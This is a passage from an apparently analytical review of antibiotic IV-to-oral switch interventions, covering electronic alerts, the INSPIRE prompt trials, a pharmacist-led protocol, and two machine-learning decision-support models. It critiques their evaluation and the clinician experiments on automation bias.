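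Berrevoets and colleagues contrast their 72% with an earlier trial of electronic reminders, in which doctors switched only 26.6%. They note that the earlier trial did not report how many patients were unsuitable, which may explain much of the gap. The Nijmegen figure would be 38% (84 of 223) if it included all flagged orders, suitable or not.

### Alert fatigue, and how to read an override

Doctors who get too many alerts, especially wrong ones, may start dismissing them unread. This is called alert fatigue, and the limit of two notices per order in Nijmegen was meant to prevent it. The program there produced only about 300 notices in four months, or three or four per working day across all the internal medicine wards.

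Even so, the share of long courses rose by about half a percentage point a month after the first drop. Over a year, that would cancel nearly a third of the 19-point gain. The rise could easily be due to chance, but fatigue could also explain it, and 13 months of data are not enough to tell which.

The INSPIRE trials, which tested prescribing prompts in American community hospitals, suggest that a high override rate is difficult to interpret as evidence of fatigue. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 29 hospitals to prompts plus education and feedback, and 30 to their usual stewardship.

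These prompts concerned the first choice of drug, not the switch to tablets. When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic (one that covers resistant bacteria) for pneumonia, the ordering system looked up the patient's estimated risk of having such bacteria. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard antibiotic, which the doctor could substitute with one click. The doctor could also override the prompt.

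Only the 10% threshold was a fixed rule. The risk estimate came from a statistical model that the researchers built from the records of 199,903 patients. An expert panel recommended the threshold, which, like TREAT's resistance weight, involves a value judgement. But the doctor could see the patient's estimated risk before deciding, which makes that value judgement easier to question.

The hospitals with prompts gave 28.4% less extended-spectrum treatment in the first three days than the hospitals with usual stewardship. Time to intensive care transfer and length of stay did not differ significantly. Yet when the prompt appeared, doctors changed the drug for only 591 of 4,718 patients and overrode the prompt for the other 87.5%.

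Most of the reduction came from orders that never triggered a prompt. Doctors in the prompt hospitals started 26.1% of patients on extended-spectrum drugs, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals. Among the 22,782 patients in the prompt hospitals, that gap amounts to about 2,100 people, more than three times the number whose doctors changed the order after seeing the prompt.

The doctors may have learned from earlier prompts or from the feedback reports on their own prescribing. The trial could not separate these effects, although Gohil and colleagues think the change came too fast for education and feedback alone to explain. Someone who judged the prompt only by its override rate would have switched it off, though it may well have been working.

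The overrides were probably too cautious on the whole. Fewer than 2% of the patients whom the model classed as low risk later had a culture that grew resistant bacteria. Even if all of those patients were among the overrides, they would account for only about one override in ten. However, cultures miss some infections, and doctors could not know the results in advance. Gohil and colleagues suggest that the estimate in the patient's record may have eased some doctors' legal worries, since it documented that the risk looked low at the time.

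Later INSPIRE results point the same way:

- In the same 59 hospitals, Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection*, found a reduction of 17.4%.
- Two further trials, in 92 hospitals, covered abdominal infections and infections of the skin and soft tissue. Both found significant reductions, according to NIH Collaboratory's *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025). A follow-up notice, NIH Collaboratory's *INSPIRE Sees Sustained Reductions in Use of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025), reports that reductions lasted.
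- Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, went back to the data from all four trials and picked out the 36,861 patients with cancer. Doctors tend to be especially wary of narrower drugs for people with weakened immunity, but extended-spectrum use still fell by 17% to 27%, depending on the infection.

An override rate would be more useful if doctors gave their reasons, as they did on the Nijmegen forms. A specialist could then tell whether a doctor rejected a bad notice or didn't read a good one.

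### A prompt that hardly anyone used

Alerts can also fail before alert fatigue sets in. ePAMS+ extended the electronic prescribing system at two hospitals in one English NHS trust. Doctors ordering an antibiotic could record how certain they were of the infection, and the system scheduled a review, with a prompt after 48 hours and links to the laboratory results.

*A complex ePrescribing antimicrobial stewardship-based (ePAMS+) intervention for hospitals* (Weir, Hinder and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of ePAMS+ before and after its launch in late 2022. The study tested whether hospitals could run the system and collect data from it, so it gives no estimate of the effect on prescribing. Staff made little use of the system, with 28 review records from the 600 admissions after the launch.

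Doctors could still order antibiotics in the usual way, and mostly did. ePAMS+ was in a different menu from the other medicines, and a doctor who wanted two antibiotics had to finish one order before starting the next. The system also launched during a crisis in which the trust declared the highest level of emergency, and none of the clinicians interviewed had done the online training. Weir and colleagues now want to make the system compulsory once they have fixed its design.

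Their interviews and observations on the wards revealed a different problem, which compulsory use would not fix. Nurses often knew more than the doctors about where a patient was in a course of antibiotics, because their day was organised around the drug rounds. They were also keen to get patients off the drip, since each intravenous dose took two nurses to give. But most could not prescribe, so they could not act on a review prompt.

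### Switching without a new order

A pharmacist protocol gives authority to someone who already checks prescriptions on the ward. Auckland City Hospital in New Zealand introduced one in May 2019 for a single drug, metronidazole, which doctors often use for abdominal infections. Algargoosh, Ritchie and colleagues explain in *The Impact of a Pharmacist-Led Intravenous to Oral Switch of Metronidazole* (2022) that the hospital chose metronidazole because more than 90% of an oral dose reaches the blood.

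Patients qualified if they were outside intensive care and could take food or medicines by mouth. The hospital's antimicrobial stewardship committee ran the programme, with the backing of the chief medical officer and the three departments that used the drug most. All clinical pharmacists had training first. Pharmacists who found a qualifying patient changed the prescription, recorded the change in the patient's notes, and told the patient and the medical team.

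American hospitals have called programmes like this "automatic". The switch is automatic only in that no doctor has to order it. A pharmacist still judges each case, so the decision is not automated.

In a sample of patients from the year before the protocol, doctors had switched 9 of 89 eligible patients to tablets. Under the protocol, pharmacists switched 63 of 93 and doctors switched two more, or 70% in all. In Nijmegen, where every switch needed a doctor's agreement, the figure was 72%. The two hospitals defined eligibility differently, so the similarity may be partly chance, but it is some evidence that most suitable patients can be switched without such a protocol.

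The higher switch rate did not shorten intravenous treatment much. The average intravenous course of metronidazole was 3.6 days before the protocol and 3.4 days under it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Algargoosh and colleagues say the later patients were sicker. Many patients with abdominal infections also get a second intravenous antibiotic, so the drip may stay in after they switch to metronidazole tablets.

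The safety evidence is reassuring but limited. Within 90 days of discharge, 24% of the patients whom pharmacists had switched were readmitted, compared with 22.5% of the others treated in the same period. The groups had only 63 and 40 patients, so by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from 15 percentage points in the protocol's favour to 18 points against it. The pharmacists also chose whom to switch, and may have left the sicker patients on intravenous antibiotics.

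The pharmacists were slow to use their new authority, switching 3 of 18 eligible patients in the first month and 14 of 18 in the last. Algargoosh and colleagues attribute the early figure to a lack of confidence. Pharmacists elsewhere have worried that juniors would make decisions beyond their expertise, and that doctors would criticise them. So once the decision was theirs, the pharmacists seem to have felt the same reluctance that keeps doctors from switching patients. Training and support from the stewardship committee helped them overcome it.

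### Who answers for the switch

Algargoosh and colleagues do not say how a doctor could refuse a switch in advance, or who would be responsible for a bad one. Doctors could object once the pharmacist had told them about the switch, and four of the 65 patients who switched went back to the intravenous drug.

If a busy doctor does nothing, the patient stays on the drip after an alert but ends up on tablets under the protocol. This is probably a large part of why protocols work, since doing nothing is the comfortable choice for a doctor who fears blame. It also means that a doctor's silence can be mistaken for approval, even if the doctor never saw the pharmacist's note.

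Suppose a woman recovering from a burst appendix is switched to tablets under a protocol like Auckland's, and her infection comes back. If she had been vomiting all morning, the pharmacist applied the rule wrongly and has to explain why. The entry in her notes shows who made the switch. If she was eating normally, the pharmacist did what the policy required, and the committee has to answer whether the policy should have covered patients like her. If her surgeon knew about an undrained abscess and read the pharmacist's note, he also has to explain why he said nothing.

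After an alert, most of these questions would go to the doctor who signed the order, even though a stewardship team chose the criteria. The protocol removes the prescriber's case-by-case judgement before the switch, but it identifies a committee accountable for the rule and a professional accountable for applying it. That trade-off seems fair when the rule is good and the committee hears about the rule's failures.

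It is less clear that the committee would hear about them. Auckland adopted the share of eligible patients who are switched as a performance indicator, and pharmacy staff see the figure every two weeks. The indicator reflects missed switches but not bad ones, so it encourages pharmacists only to switch more patients. Nijmegen's arrangement was better in this respect because its weekly meeting covered good and bad decisions, both to switch and not to switch.

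### Why the result may not carry over to more complex systems

The Auckland rule fits into one sentence, and the Nijmegen checks fit into a short list. People who approve a rule this short can read all of it and think of patients it would get wrong. A pharmacist can notice when a patient falls outside it, and an investigator can later find out which condition failed. INSPIRE's model, which drew on more than 50 variables, is harder to approve in this way. A panel can debate a 10% threshold, but it mostly needs tests on past patients to decide whether to trust the estimates. The same is true of machine-learning models of the switch.

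Metronidazole is also an unusually easy drug to write a rule for. The Nijmegen program covered many antibiotics and used more checks, but 40% of the notices the specialist could assess were wrong. The form doctors filled in listed reasons against switching that the program did not test for directly, such as an unstable patient or bacteria that no oral drug would treat. A pharmacist with authority to switch patients would have had to catch all 78 who should not have been switched, as the doctors did, and software that changed prescriptions by itself would have put them all on tablets.

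## Two models for the switch, a traffic light and a ranked list

Two research groups in London have applied machine learning to the switch, using software that works out its own rule from past records. A team at Imperial College London trained a model on doctors' past decisions and displays its score as a traffic light. A model from University College London (UCL) forecasts each patient's vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, and lists the most stable patients first. With both models, the prescriber still orders the switch. The models differ mainly in what counts as the right answer, and this affects what a prescriber agrees with by following the advice.

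### What the Imperial model learned from

William Bolton, who led the 2022 proposal to build ethics into antibiotic software, also led the work on the Imperial model. For *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* (2024), Bolton, Wilson and colleagues used records from intensive care, where staff take measurements often. The main set covers 8,694 stays at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. A second set, eICU, supplied 1,668 stays from hospitals across the United States. All the patients had received both intravenous and oral antibiotics in intensive care, with no more than seven days of intravenous treatment.

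The team started from the UKHSA criteria and chose ten related measurements: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, three blood pressure readings, and the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. They left out white cell count and C-reactive protein because many records lacked them, they need a blood test, and the national criteria do not require them.

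Software then summarised each measurement for the day and for the whole stay, and compared it with the day before, producing 960 numbers for each patient-day. Bolton and colleagues kept the numbers that best predicted the route, and built a short model that uses five of them and a long model that uses 37. Both are neural networks, programs that adjust many internal weights until their output fits a set of examples.

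The records do not show whether or when anyone considered a switch, so the team labelled each patient-day by the treatment given. A day with any intravenous antibiotic counts as "don't switch", and a day with only oral antibiotics counts as "switch". The model therefore estimates how closely a patient-day resembles the days on which these doctors had their patients on oral antibiotics alone, which is related to readiness to switch but not the same as it.

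The labels also count every day on oral antibiotics after the switch as a positive example. A woman who moves to tablets on Tuesday and stays until Thursday contributes three positive examples, although advice to switch could only have helped her on Tuesday or earlier. A model can do well on this data partly by recognising patients who have already switched.

### From a score to a traffic light

The network gives each patient-day a score between 0 and 1, and Bolton and colleagues set two cut-offs. For the long model, the lenient cut-off is 0.52, which gives the best balance between catching oral days and avoiding false alarms. The strict cut-off is 0.79, which produces fewer false alarms but misses more oral days. A score below 0.52 means "don't switch", a score between the two means "potentially", and a score above 0.79 means "do switch".

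For more detail, a doctor can open a page that shows similar past patients, which measurements counted most, and whether the model was right about those patients. The team designed this page with infection specialists, reasoning that clinicians rely heavily on earlier cases when they choose antibiotics. MYCIN explained its advice by displaying the rule it had used, whereas here the doctor has to judge how closely the earlier patients resemble the current one.

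The measurements behind the resemblance are hard to check at the bedside. One of the short model's five inputs reflects how predictable the patient's systolic blood pressure has been over the whole stay, and another reflects how much of the variation in the movement part of the coma score is slow rather than fast. Both may well track recovery, but no doctor can read them off a chart. When the page marks an earlier prediction as right, it means only that the prediction matched the decision of the doctors who treated that patient.

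### What a thousand patient-days look like

The team tested the models on the half of the Boston stays that they had kept out of the design work. They split this half into training and testing stays ten times and averaged the results. At the strict cut-off, the long model flagged 61% of oral days and 10% of intravenous days, and 55% of its flags fell on oral days. These rates imply that about one patient-day in six was an oral day.

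Bolton and colleagues publish the rates but not the counts. The table below gives approximate counts for 1,000 patient-days, back-calculated from the long model's rates at both cut-offs.

| Traffic light | Patient was on tablets | Patient was on the drip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do switch | 102 | 83 | 185 |
| Potentially | 40 | 125 | 165 |
| Don't switch | 25 | 625 | 650 |
| Total | 167 | 833 | 1,000 |

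The model signals "do switch" on 185 days, and on 83 of them the patient was still receiving intravenous treatment. Standard scoring counts all 83 as false positives, but the label records only that the patient received intravenous treatment that day, not whether they needed it. If late switching was even roughly as common in Boston as in the English audits, the model was right on some of those days and the doctor was late to switch. The data don't distinguish those days from others when the model may have been wrong because the patient had an undrained abscess or couldn't swallow.

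The same doubt applies to the 65 oral days without a green light, since a few of those patients may have switched too early. So the false positive rate of 10% is a rate of disagreement with past doctors. A hospital that quoted it to prescribers as an error rate would misinform them, though it is hard to say whether the true error rate is higher or lower.

Accuracy is even less informative here. At the strict cut-off, the long model matched the doctors' decisions on 85% of days, but predicting "don't switch" every day would have matched them on about 83%.

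A more useful comparison is with a simple rule that Bolton and colleagues took from the national criteria. It signals a switch once the temperature has stayed between 36 and 38°C for 24 hours and the Early Warning Score is falling. This rule flagged 75% of oral days and 43% of intravenous days. At the lenient cut-off the long model flagged 85% and 25%, so it matched past practice much better. That doesn't show that the model gives better advice, because the rule's extra flags include patients who met two of the national criteria while their doctors kept them on intravenous antibiotics. Software for the switch is supposed to find such patients.

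The paper's main result is an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC is normally the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on a cut-off, but Bolton and colleagues report a different AUROC for each cut-off. Their figures match the average of the share of oral days flagged and the share of intravenous days not flagged, which at the lenient cut-off is (0.85 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.80. They seem to have calculated AUROC from the model's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. If so, the model may rank patients somewhat better than an AUROC of 0.80 would normally mean, and the figure cannot be compared with the AUROC of other models.

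At the strict cut-off, the long model first signalled a switch before the doctors made one for 28% of patients, agreed with their timing for 41%, and came later for 31%. At the lenient cut-off, it was early for 51%. Bolton and colleagues found that patients had the shortest stays when the predicted and actual switch fell close together, and they suggest that the model's advice could therefore be useful. They also found that after two days of intravenous treatment, patients who moved to tablets spent another 1.03 days in intensive care on average, compared with 1.70 for those who stayed on the drip. This difference is weak evidence for switching sooner, because doctors tend to switch patients who are recovering and would have left intensive care sooner anyway.

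### Other hospitals and small groups

The eICU records came from many hospitals with sicker patients. The team trained the Boston model further on eICU stays before testing it. So the result supports the method, but it doesn't show that another hospital could use the Boston model unchanged.

Performance dropped even with the extra training. At the strict cut-off, the long model gave a green light to 33% of oral days and 6% of intravenous days. Bolton and colleagues think performance fell partly because practice varies between hospitals, so one model has to approximate many prescribing patterns. That seems plausible, and it implies that the model is predicting local habits as well as the patient's condition.

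To test fairness, the team checked whether each model's agreement with doctors at the lenient cut-off was similar across groups defined by age, sex, race, insurance, language and marital status. A group passed if the model flagged its oral days at a rate no more than 10 percentage points below the overall rate, and its intravenous days at a rate no more than 10 points above the overall rate. The long model failed only for patients aged around 30. The short model failed for patients aged around 90, Native American patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes.

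A developer can try to fix such failures by giving groups different cut-offs, but this may move the problem to another group. One adjustment to the short model brought patients aged around 90 within the limit but raised the false positive rate for patients aged around 20 from 29% to 61%.

No adjustment worked for the short model in Native American patients. The long model passed for this group, but right at the limit. It flagged 35% of their intravenous days against 25% overall, and the 35% figure had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across the ten runs. A test set included on average only 11 Native American patients, too few to show whether a model is fair. Bolton and colleagues describe the models as "reasonably fair" overall and call for more data on minority groups.

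This kind of test has another weakness when the labels come from past practice. If doctors had kept one group of patients on the drip longer than necessary, a model that learned to do the same would count as correct on the extra days and pass the test for that group.

### What the traffic light leaves out

The Imperial model's inputs don't include the type of infection or whether the patient can absorb a tablet. Bolton and colleagues left both out because much of the data was missing or in an unsuitable form, and because the evidence about which infections need a drip keeps changing. So the model could give a green light to a patient with meningitis and steady vital signs when the national criteria call for special consideration.

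The team's own results suggest this matters. They looked at patients fed entirely through a vein, as a stand-in for patients with poor absorption. At the lenient cut-off, the long model flagged 43% of these patients' intravenous days, compared with 25% for patients in general. At the strict cut-off it flagged 12%, close to the overall rate, though this figure varied a lot from run to run. A prescriber would be wise to doubt a "potentially" label for anyone whose gut is not working.

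The data also included only patients who had received tablets at some point in intensive care, so it left out those whom doctors kept on the drip throughout. Some of those patients stayed on the drip for a good reason that their vital signs did not show, and the model has had little chance to learn from such cases.

Bolton and colleagues propose adding fixed rules that would block a switch suggestion for patients with certain infections, malabsorption, a weakened immune system or recent vomiting. This would put checks like Nijmegen's on top of a neural network. The rules would work only if the software could read the relevant facts. In the earlier pneumonia example, it could not read about the vomiting because that was recorded on a paper chart.

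### Forecasting the patient's condition

The UCL model avoids asking what doctors did. At nine each morning it takes the last 48 hours of five vital signs and forecasts them until nine that evening. It then checks the forecasts against fixed ranges. Ross and colleagues used these:

| Vital sign | Range that counts as ready |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 36 to 38°C |
| Heart rate | 41 to 90 beats a minute |
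| Breathing rate | 9 to 20 breaths a minute |
| Systolic blood pressure | 101 to 219 mmHg |
| Oxygen saturation | above 94% |

They set the ranges with the microbiology team at University College London Hospitals (UCLH) and based them on the levels at which the NHS early warning score begins to add points.

The forecasts come from a neural process, a type of neural network that copes with measurements taken at irregular times and predicts a spread of likely values, not just one. The software divides the 12 hours into four blocks of three hours. For each vital sign in each block, it works out the probability that the value will be in range. It then multiplies the 20 probabilities together:

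probability of being ready = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

If all 20 probabilities were 97%, the result would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A patient can therefore look fine on every measurement and still have only about an even chance of staying in range on all of them until the evening. The software sorts patients by this probability and gives the reviewers the list.

Ross and colleagues tested the model on 10,584 admissions to UCLH from 2024 onwards and on 6,333 from the same Boston hospital that Imperial used. Its heart rate forecasts at UCLH were off by 7.6 beats a minute on average. Assuming that the last reading would continue gave an error of 8.8, so the forecasts help, but not by much. In ranking UCLH patients by readiness, the model had an AUROC of 0.86. Two other methods that predicted readiness directly, without forecasts, did about as well or slightly better.

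The team chose forecasting because clinicians can inspect the result. For example, a doctor who sees that a patient is low on the list because the model expects a pulse of 95 can disregard that forecast if the patient's pulse is always 95. A hospital can also change a vital sign's range or drop the sign without retraining the forecaster. Clinicians and hospitals can't inspect or adjust the short Imperial model's measure of blood pressure predictability in these ways.

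Stray readings and brief spikes in vital-sign records make the standard model's forecasts too uncertain, so it underestimates how likely patients are to be ready to switch. This does little harm to the order of the list, but Ross and colleagues recommend a tuned version whenever someone is going to read the probability itself. The tuned version has an extra component trained directly on which patients met the criteria. Its percentages are more trustworthy, but they are harder to trace because they are no longer the product of the forecast probabilities. A hospital that changed its criteria would presumably have to retrain the extra component.

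### The objection to learning from past decisions

Ross and colleagues argue that a model trained on what clinicians did will learn their delays along with their good judgement. Evidence has been growing that many infections need less intravenous treatment than doctors used to give, but a model trained on records from 2008 to 2019 would keep recommending the practice of those years. It would also be least reliable in unusual cases, where a doctor most needs advice.

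Ross and colleagues also criticize how the Imperial team identified a switch. They say the team took the earliest start and latest end of all the intravenous prescriptions in a stay, and did the same for the oral ones, which mislabels or excludes patients with complicated treatment. The team also did not check whether the oral drug replaced the intravenous one. Broad-spectrum antibiotics can cause a gut infection with the bacterium *C. difficile*, and doctors may then stop the drip and give an oral antibiotic, often vancomycin, to treat it. In the Imperial data, this looks like a successful switch even though the patient has a new infection.

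In the Imperial paper's Boston test set, vancomycin made up about 14% of the oral antibiotics. Oral vancomycin hardly enters the blood and doctors use it mainly against *C. difficile*, so few of those prescriptions can have continued treatment that began on the drip. The share of wrong labels may be lower than 14%, because some patients would also have been taking another antibiotic, but it is probably not negligible.

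Bolton and colleagues had already conceded part of the first objection. They wrote that their predictions rest on historical prescribing and may be "out of date", that the model uses only a snapshot of the patient, and that they had tested it only on American intensive care. The two teams therefore agree on many of the facts but disagree about whether a model with these limitations is still a useful starting point.

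A model trained on thousands of decisions smooths over individual lapses, so Ross and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that the best such a model can do is reproduce suboptimal behaviour. If most doctors switch a certain kind of patient on the third day and one busy doctor forgets, the model can still correctly signal a switch on the third day. But it cannot correct a delay that most doctors share. If nearly everyone waits until the fifth day when the third would do, the two extra days look like correct practice in the training data. The delays that hospitals most want to end probably include both kinds. Hierarchy and pressure of work cause lapses, while a belief that intravenous drugs are stronger causes shared delay.

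Ross and colleagues also acknowledge a middle way. Experts could review past switches and train a model only on those they judge appropriate. This would take a lot of specialist time, and the result would depend on which experts made the selection.

### What normal vital signs leave out

The UCL model's definition of the right answer covers only whether the patient's vital signs will stay in range. The reviewer has to consider the type of infection, the choice of drug and whether the patient can swallow. Ross and colleagues say this makes the definition incomplete, and that only clinicians reviewing real patients could show how good a stand-in it is.

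A missing measurement counts as normal, so if nobody took a patient's temperature between noon and three, that block cannot fail the temperature test. The team chose this because gaps are common and the alternative would have classed few patients as ready. They add that users must know about it. All else equal, a patient whom staff measure less often has fewer chances to fail, which is awkward on an understaffed ward.

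The fixed ranges work poorly for some patients. Someone with chronic lung disease whose oxygen saturation is normally 90% would never count as ready, however well they had recovered from the infection. A reviewer could allow for this, but only after reaching that patient on the list.

The definition also doesn't include how the antibiotic is given. The forecasts use only vital signs, and the team tested the readiness scores on days that began with the patient on intravenous antibiotics or within 36 hours of an intravenous order ending. Good results on those days show that the model can identify patients who stay stable on the drip or soon after it, but they don't directly show that a patient with a high score would stay stable after an earlier switch to tablets. The difference between the drip and tablets may be small for drugs that the gut absorbs almost completely, but it could matter for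 others.

Ross and colleagues include a less successful example, an intensive care patient for whom the model's score would have supported switching earlier than the doctors did. The patient became more unwell at about the time of the actual switch, and the record does not show whether the switch contributed. The forecasts can miss a sudden deterioration because they assume that the next 12 hours will resemble the recent past.

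Few patients in either set of records had usable laboratory results on bacteria, so some may not have had a bacterial infection. The team points out that this is normal for patients on intravenous antibiotics. Ranking a patient without a bacterial infection near the top of the list might prompt the reviewer to stop the antibiotic, which would be better than switching it.

### Forty ready patients and five reviews

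The UCL team chose its main measure to match how it expects hospitals to use the list. Each day, the team took the five patients with the highest scores and calculated the share who went on to meet the criteria. At UCLH, this was 88% for the standard version and 90% for the tuned one. Patients met the criteria on 40.2% of days overall, so both results are about 2.2 times the rate expected from picking five patients at random. In the Boston intensive care records, where only 12.2% of patient-days qualified, about 40% of the top five met the criteria, so three of the five reviews would typically go to patients who did not.

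Suppose a hospital has 100 patients on intravenous antibiotics, 40 of them meet the criteria for the switch, and the stewardship team has time to review the top five on the ranked list. Four or five of those reviewed will qualify, compared with about two if the team chose at random, so the list helps a busy team. But the other 35 or 36 patients who meet the same criteria get no review from the team that day.

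So the order of the list determines which five of the 40 patients a specialist reviews, even though the software doesn't switch anyone itself. A better model would barely help the others, because even a perfect list would leave 35 ready patients unreviewed. More reviews or a different way of choosing the five would help them.

The list ranks patients by predicted stability, not by how much they would gain from a review. Suppose a man with endocarditis needs several weeks of intravenous treatment. His vital signs are normal by the second week, so he may be at the top of the list every morning, and the evaluation counts him as a success each time. Patients like him, who stay on intravenous treatment for reasons that vital signs do not show, will tend to collect near the top. A woman with a simple kidney infection and a pulse of 92 will be further down, although a review might get her home that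 afternoon. Some of the most stable patients also have doctors who were about to switch them anyway.

To solve the first problem, a hospital could let reviewers take the man with endocarditis off the list for a week. It could also order the list differently, for example by days on the drip, or by whether antibiotics are the only reason the patient still has a line, which Bolton and colleagues suggest such systems should consider. It might even favour switches that would help other people. In the Boston records, 70% of patients moved to narrower treatment when they switched, so the benefit to other people varied between patients. Each ordering favours different patients, so choosing one is a value judgement, like setting TREAT's resistance weight. This judgement is easier to overlook because the software recommends no treatment.

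The ranked list also makes it harder to assign blame. If the woman with the kidney infection is thirtieth on the list and develops a bloodstream infection from her line two days later, no reviewer made a mistake about her, because none had looked at her case. Her ward doctors should have considered the switch themselves. The managers decided the team would have time for five reviews, and the designers decided how the list would rank patients. An investigator would need a copy of the list as it stood that morning to work out who should have acted.

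### Whether anyone has tested these models prospectively

All the results so far come from old records. Ross and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has evaluated a machine-learning system for the switch prospectively, by following patients from the present onwards. Two presentations by Bolton complicate this claim.

Bolton (2023), in the conference slides *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, gives results for patients at Imperial College Healthcare, the NHS trust linked to the university. The model flagged 66% of positive days and 23% of negative ones in one column, and 80% and 46% in the column beside it, headed "prospective data". The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.77, so the model still ranked patients about as well, but far more of them passed the cut-off. This is a particular weakness of a traffic light, because a general shift in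 the scores changes the colours but would not affect a ranked list, which depends only on the order.

Bolton gave the second talk in April 2025 at ESCMID Global, a congress on infectious diseases in Vienna. CiplaMed's *Prospective Evaluation of A Machine Learning-Based Decision Support System*, a drug company's summary of the talk, describes a test on 500 patients. The reference answers came from surveys at the Imperial trust in which pharmacists had reviewed the decisions. The model's performance dropped at first because, according to the summary, what doctors had prescribed didn't match what would have been best. After the team altered the model, it agreed more closely with the experts and had a lower false positive rate.

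That drop, which comes from the Imperial team's own work, is some of the best evidence for the UCL team's objection, because a model trained on past prescribing did worse when tested against expert judgement. The alteration suggests that the problem is at least partly fixable, but CiplaMed gives no figures for the improvement and does not mention testing the altered model on new patients. Developers who adjust a model after seeing its mistakes will usually get a better score on the same cases.

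By then, the tool had also become a web app in which a clinician types in details such as the diagnosis, temperature and C-reactive protein, and receives a recommendation with reasons. This fills some of the gaps in the 2024 model, but doctors have to enter data by hand again, which was one reason MYCIN wasn't used on the wards.

So the claim by Ross and colleagues is too broad if a prospective evaluation includes comparing a model's answers with experts' answers for new patients, as the Imperial team appears to have done. The claim still seems right in the sense that matters most to a hospital. Elsewhere in their paper, Ross and colleagues describe that kind of evaluation as using the system in practice and measuring switching rates, days of intravenous treatment, patient outcomes and clinicians' decisions. The summary of the Vienna talk reports none of these, and it describes multi-centre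 trials, integration with hospital systems and regulatory approval as future work. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) tested how prescribers reacted to the Imperial system's advice, but on written cases.

INSPIRE has shown that a statistical model that advises on the first choice of antibiotic can be tested in a trial on real wards. Ross and colleagues think that any hospital introducing a system to advise on the switch would probably also need training and policy changes. A fair trial would then have to give the comparison wards the same training and policies without the software, which the Nijmegen study did not do.

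## An experiment with 42 prescribers

A model's effect on patients depends on what prescribers do with its advice, which can't be learned from old records. In 2024 the Imperial team tested its model with 42 clinicians, using written cases. Their answers did not affect any patient's treatment, but the experiment seems to be the most direct evidence so far on how prescribers react to software that advises on the switch.

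### Twelve cases, with and without the system

The participants worked at 23 UK hospitals. Twenty-six were consultants and 16 were in training grades, and a third of all participants specialised in infectious diseases. After an interview about prescribing and AI, each read 12 vignettes (short written cases) in a web app. Each vignette described a patient on intravenous antibiotics, and the clinician had to decide whether the patient was suitable for tablets.

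*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* reports an experiment in which 42 clinicians, divided into two groups, each made decisions on 12 cases. For each case, one group saw only the standard information, which included the patient's data and the UKHSA decision aid. The other group also saw the system, which added a recommendation from the AI model, another from a program that applied guideline rules, and optional pages explaining the advice. The experiment produced 504 decisions, about half of them made with the system.

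### The difference came from one case

Most decisions were similar with and without the system, and prescribers took about two and a half minutes per case either way.

Where a statistically significant difference appeared, clinicians were less likely to switch patients to tablets when they used the system. The odds of choosing tablets with the system were about an eighth of the odds without it (odds ratio 0.13, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.50). An effect that large across all 504 decisions wouldn't fit with most decisions staying the same. If clinicians had chosen tablets half the time without the system, they would have chosen them only about 12% of the time with it.

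The published numbers are consistent with a single case. If 15 of 21 clinicians chose to switch without the system and 5 of 21 others chose to switch with it, the odds ratio would be 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.50, and the standard test statistic would be 7.73. These all match the published values. Counts of 16 and 6 would fit equally well. The headline result therefore almost certainly describes a difference of ten clinicians on one patient.

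With 12 cases to compare, a gap this large would appear in at least one of them about 6% of the time even if the system had no effect. The team also reported lower odds of switching in a regression on all the decisions, but the regression includes this case, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the odds ratio suggests.

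In the case that made the difference, the AI model and the guideline program both advised against switching, so the effect may not be due to the AI model alone. The patient's real doctors had also continued the drip, and the advice counts as correct on that basis. But most of the clinicians who saw only the standard information thought the patient was ready for tablets. The system may have prevented ten clinicians from switching too early, or it may have led them away from a good decision by repeating the original hospital's delay. The experiment cannot show which, because it had no independent right answer.

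Half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, and in most cases they were probably right. But a prescriber who has to explain a decision later may leave out the AI's advice without realizing that it influenced them.

### Whether the clinicians resisted wrong advice

In some cases the AI's recommendation was wrong according to the study's reference answers, and clinicians often kept to their own judgement. The team concludes that clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account from CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, goes further and presents the finding as a challenge to concerns about automation bias.

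The experiment was too small to support that. Suppose that 5 of 21 clinicians get a case wrong without the system, and 12 of 21 get it wrong after seeing a bad recommendation. Errors have more than doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant by the test that fits the team's published result (p is about 0.06). Moderate automation bias could therefore have affected every case with wrong advice without producing a significant difference in any of them.

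The participants were also unusually well placed to resist the AI's advice. The team recruited through personal networks and the email list of the British Infection Association, and 42 of the 59 people who were contacted or responded completed the study. They were largely senior people with an interest in infection, and they knew that someone was studying how they used AI. A junior doctor covering several wards at night has less experience and less time to question a recommendation. Written cases also leave out most of the pressure of the more typical setting that Imperial College London's *Understanding antimicrobial resistance* describes, in which a resident doctor sees a patient late in the day, the guidelines are long, and the consultant wants a decision.

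In an experiment, unlike on a ward, researchers can plant wrong advice without hurting anyone. A better experiment would include more wrong advice, put clinicians under time pressure, and separate the recommendation from the information that comes with it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment along these lines, with 35 clinicians from six hospital systems. They watched videos of simulated emergencies, with a vital signs monitor and a countdown clock, and made decisions about blood transfusion and brain surgery. Each clinician worked without AI, with an AI summary of the information, and with the summary plus a recommendation. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the recommendation. The Imperial experiment cannot isolate that effect because it presented two recommendations and their explanations together.

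### Why advice to wait may be easier to follow

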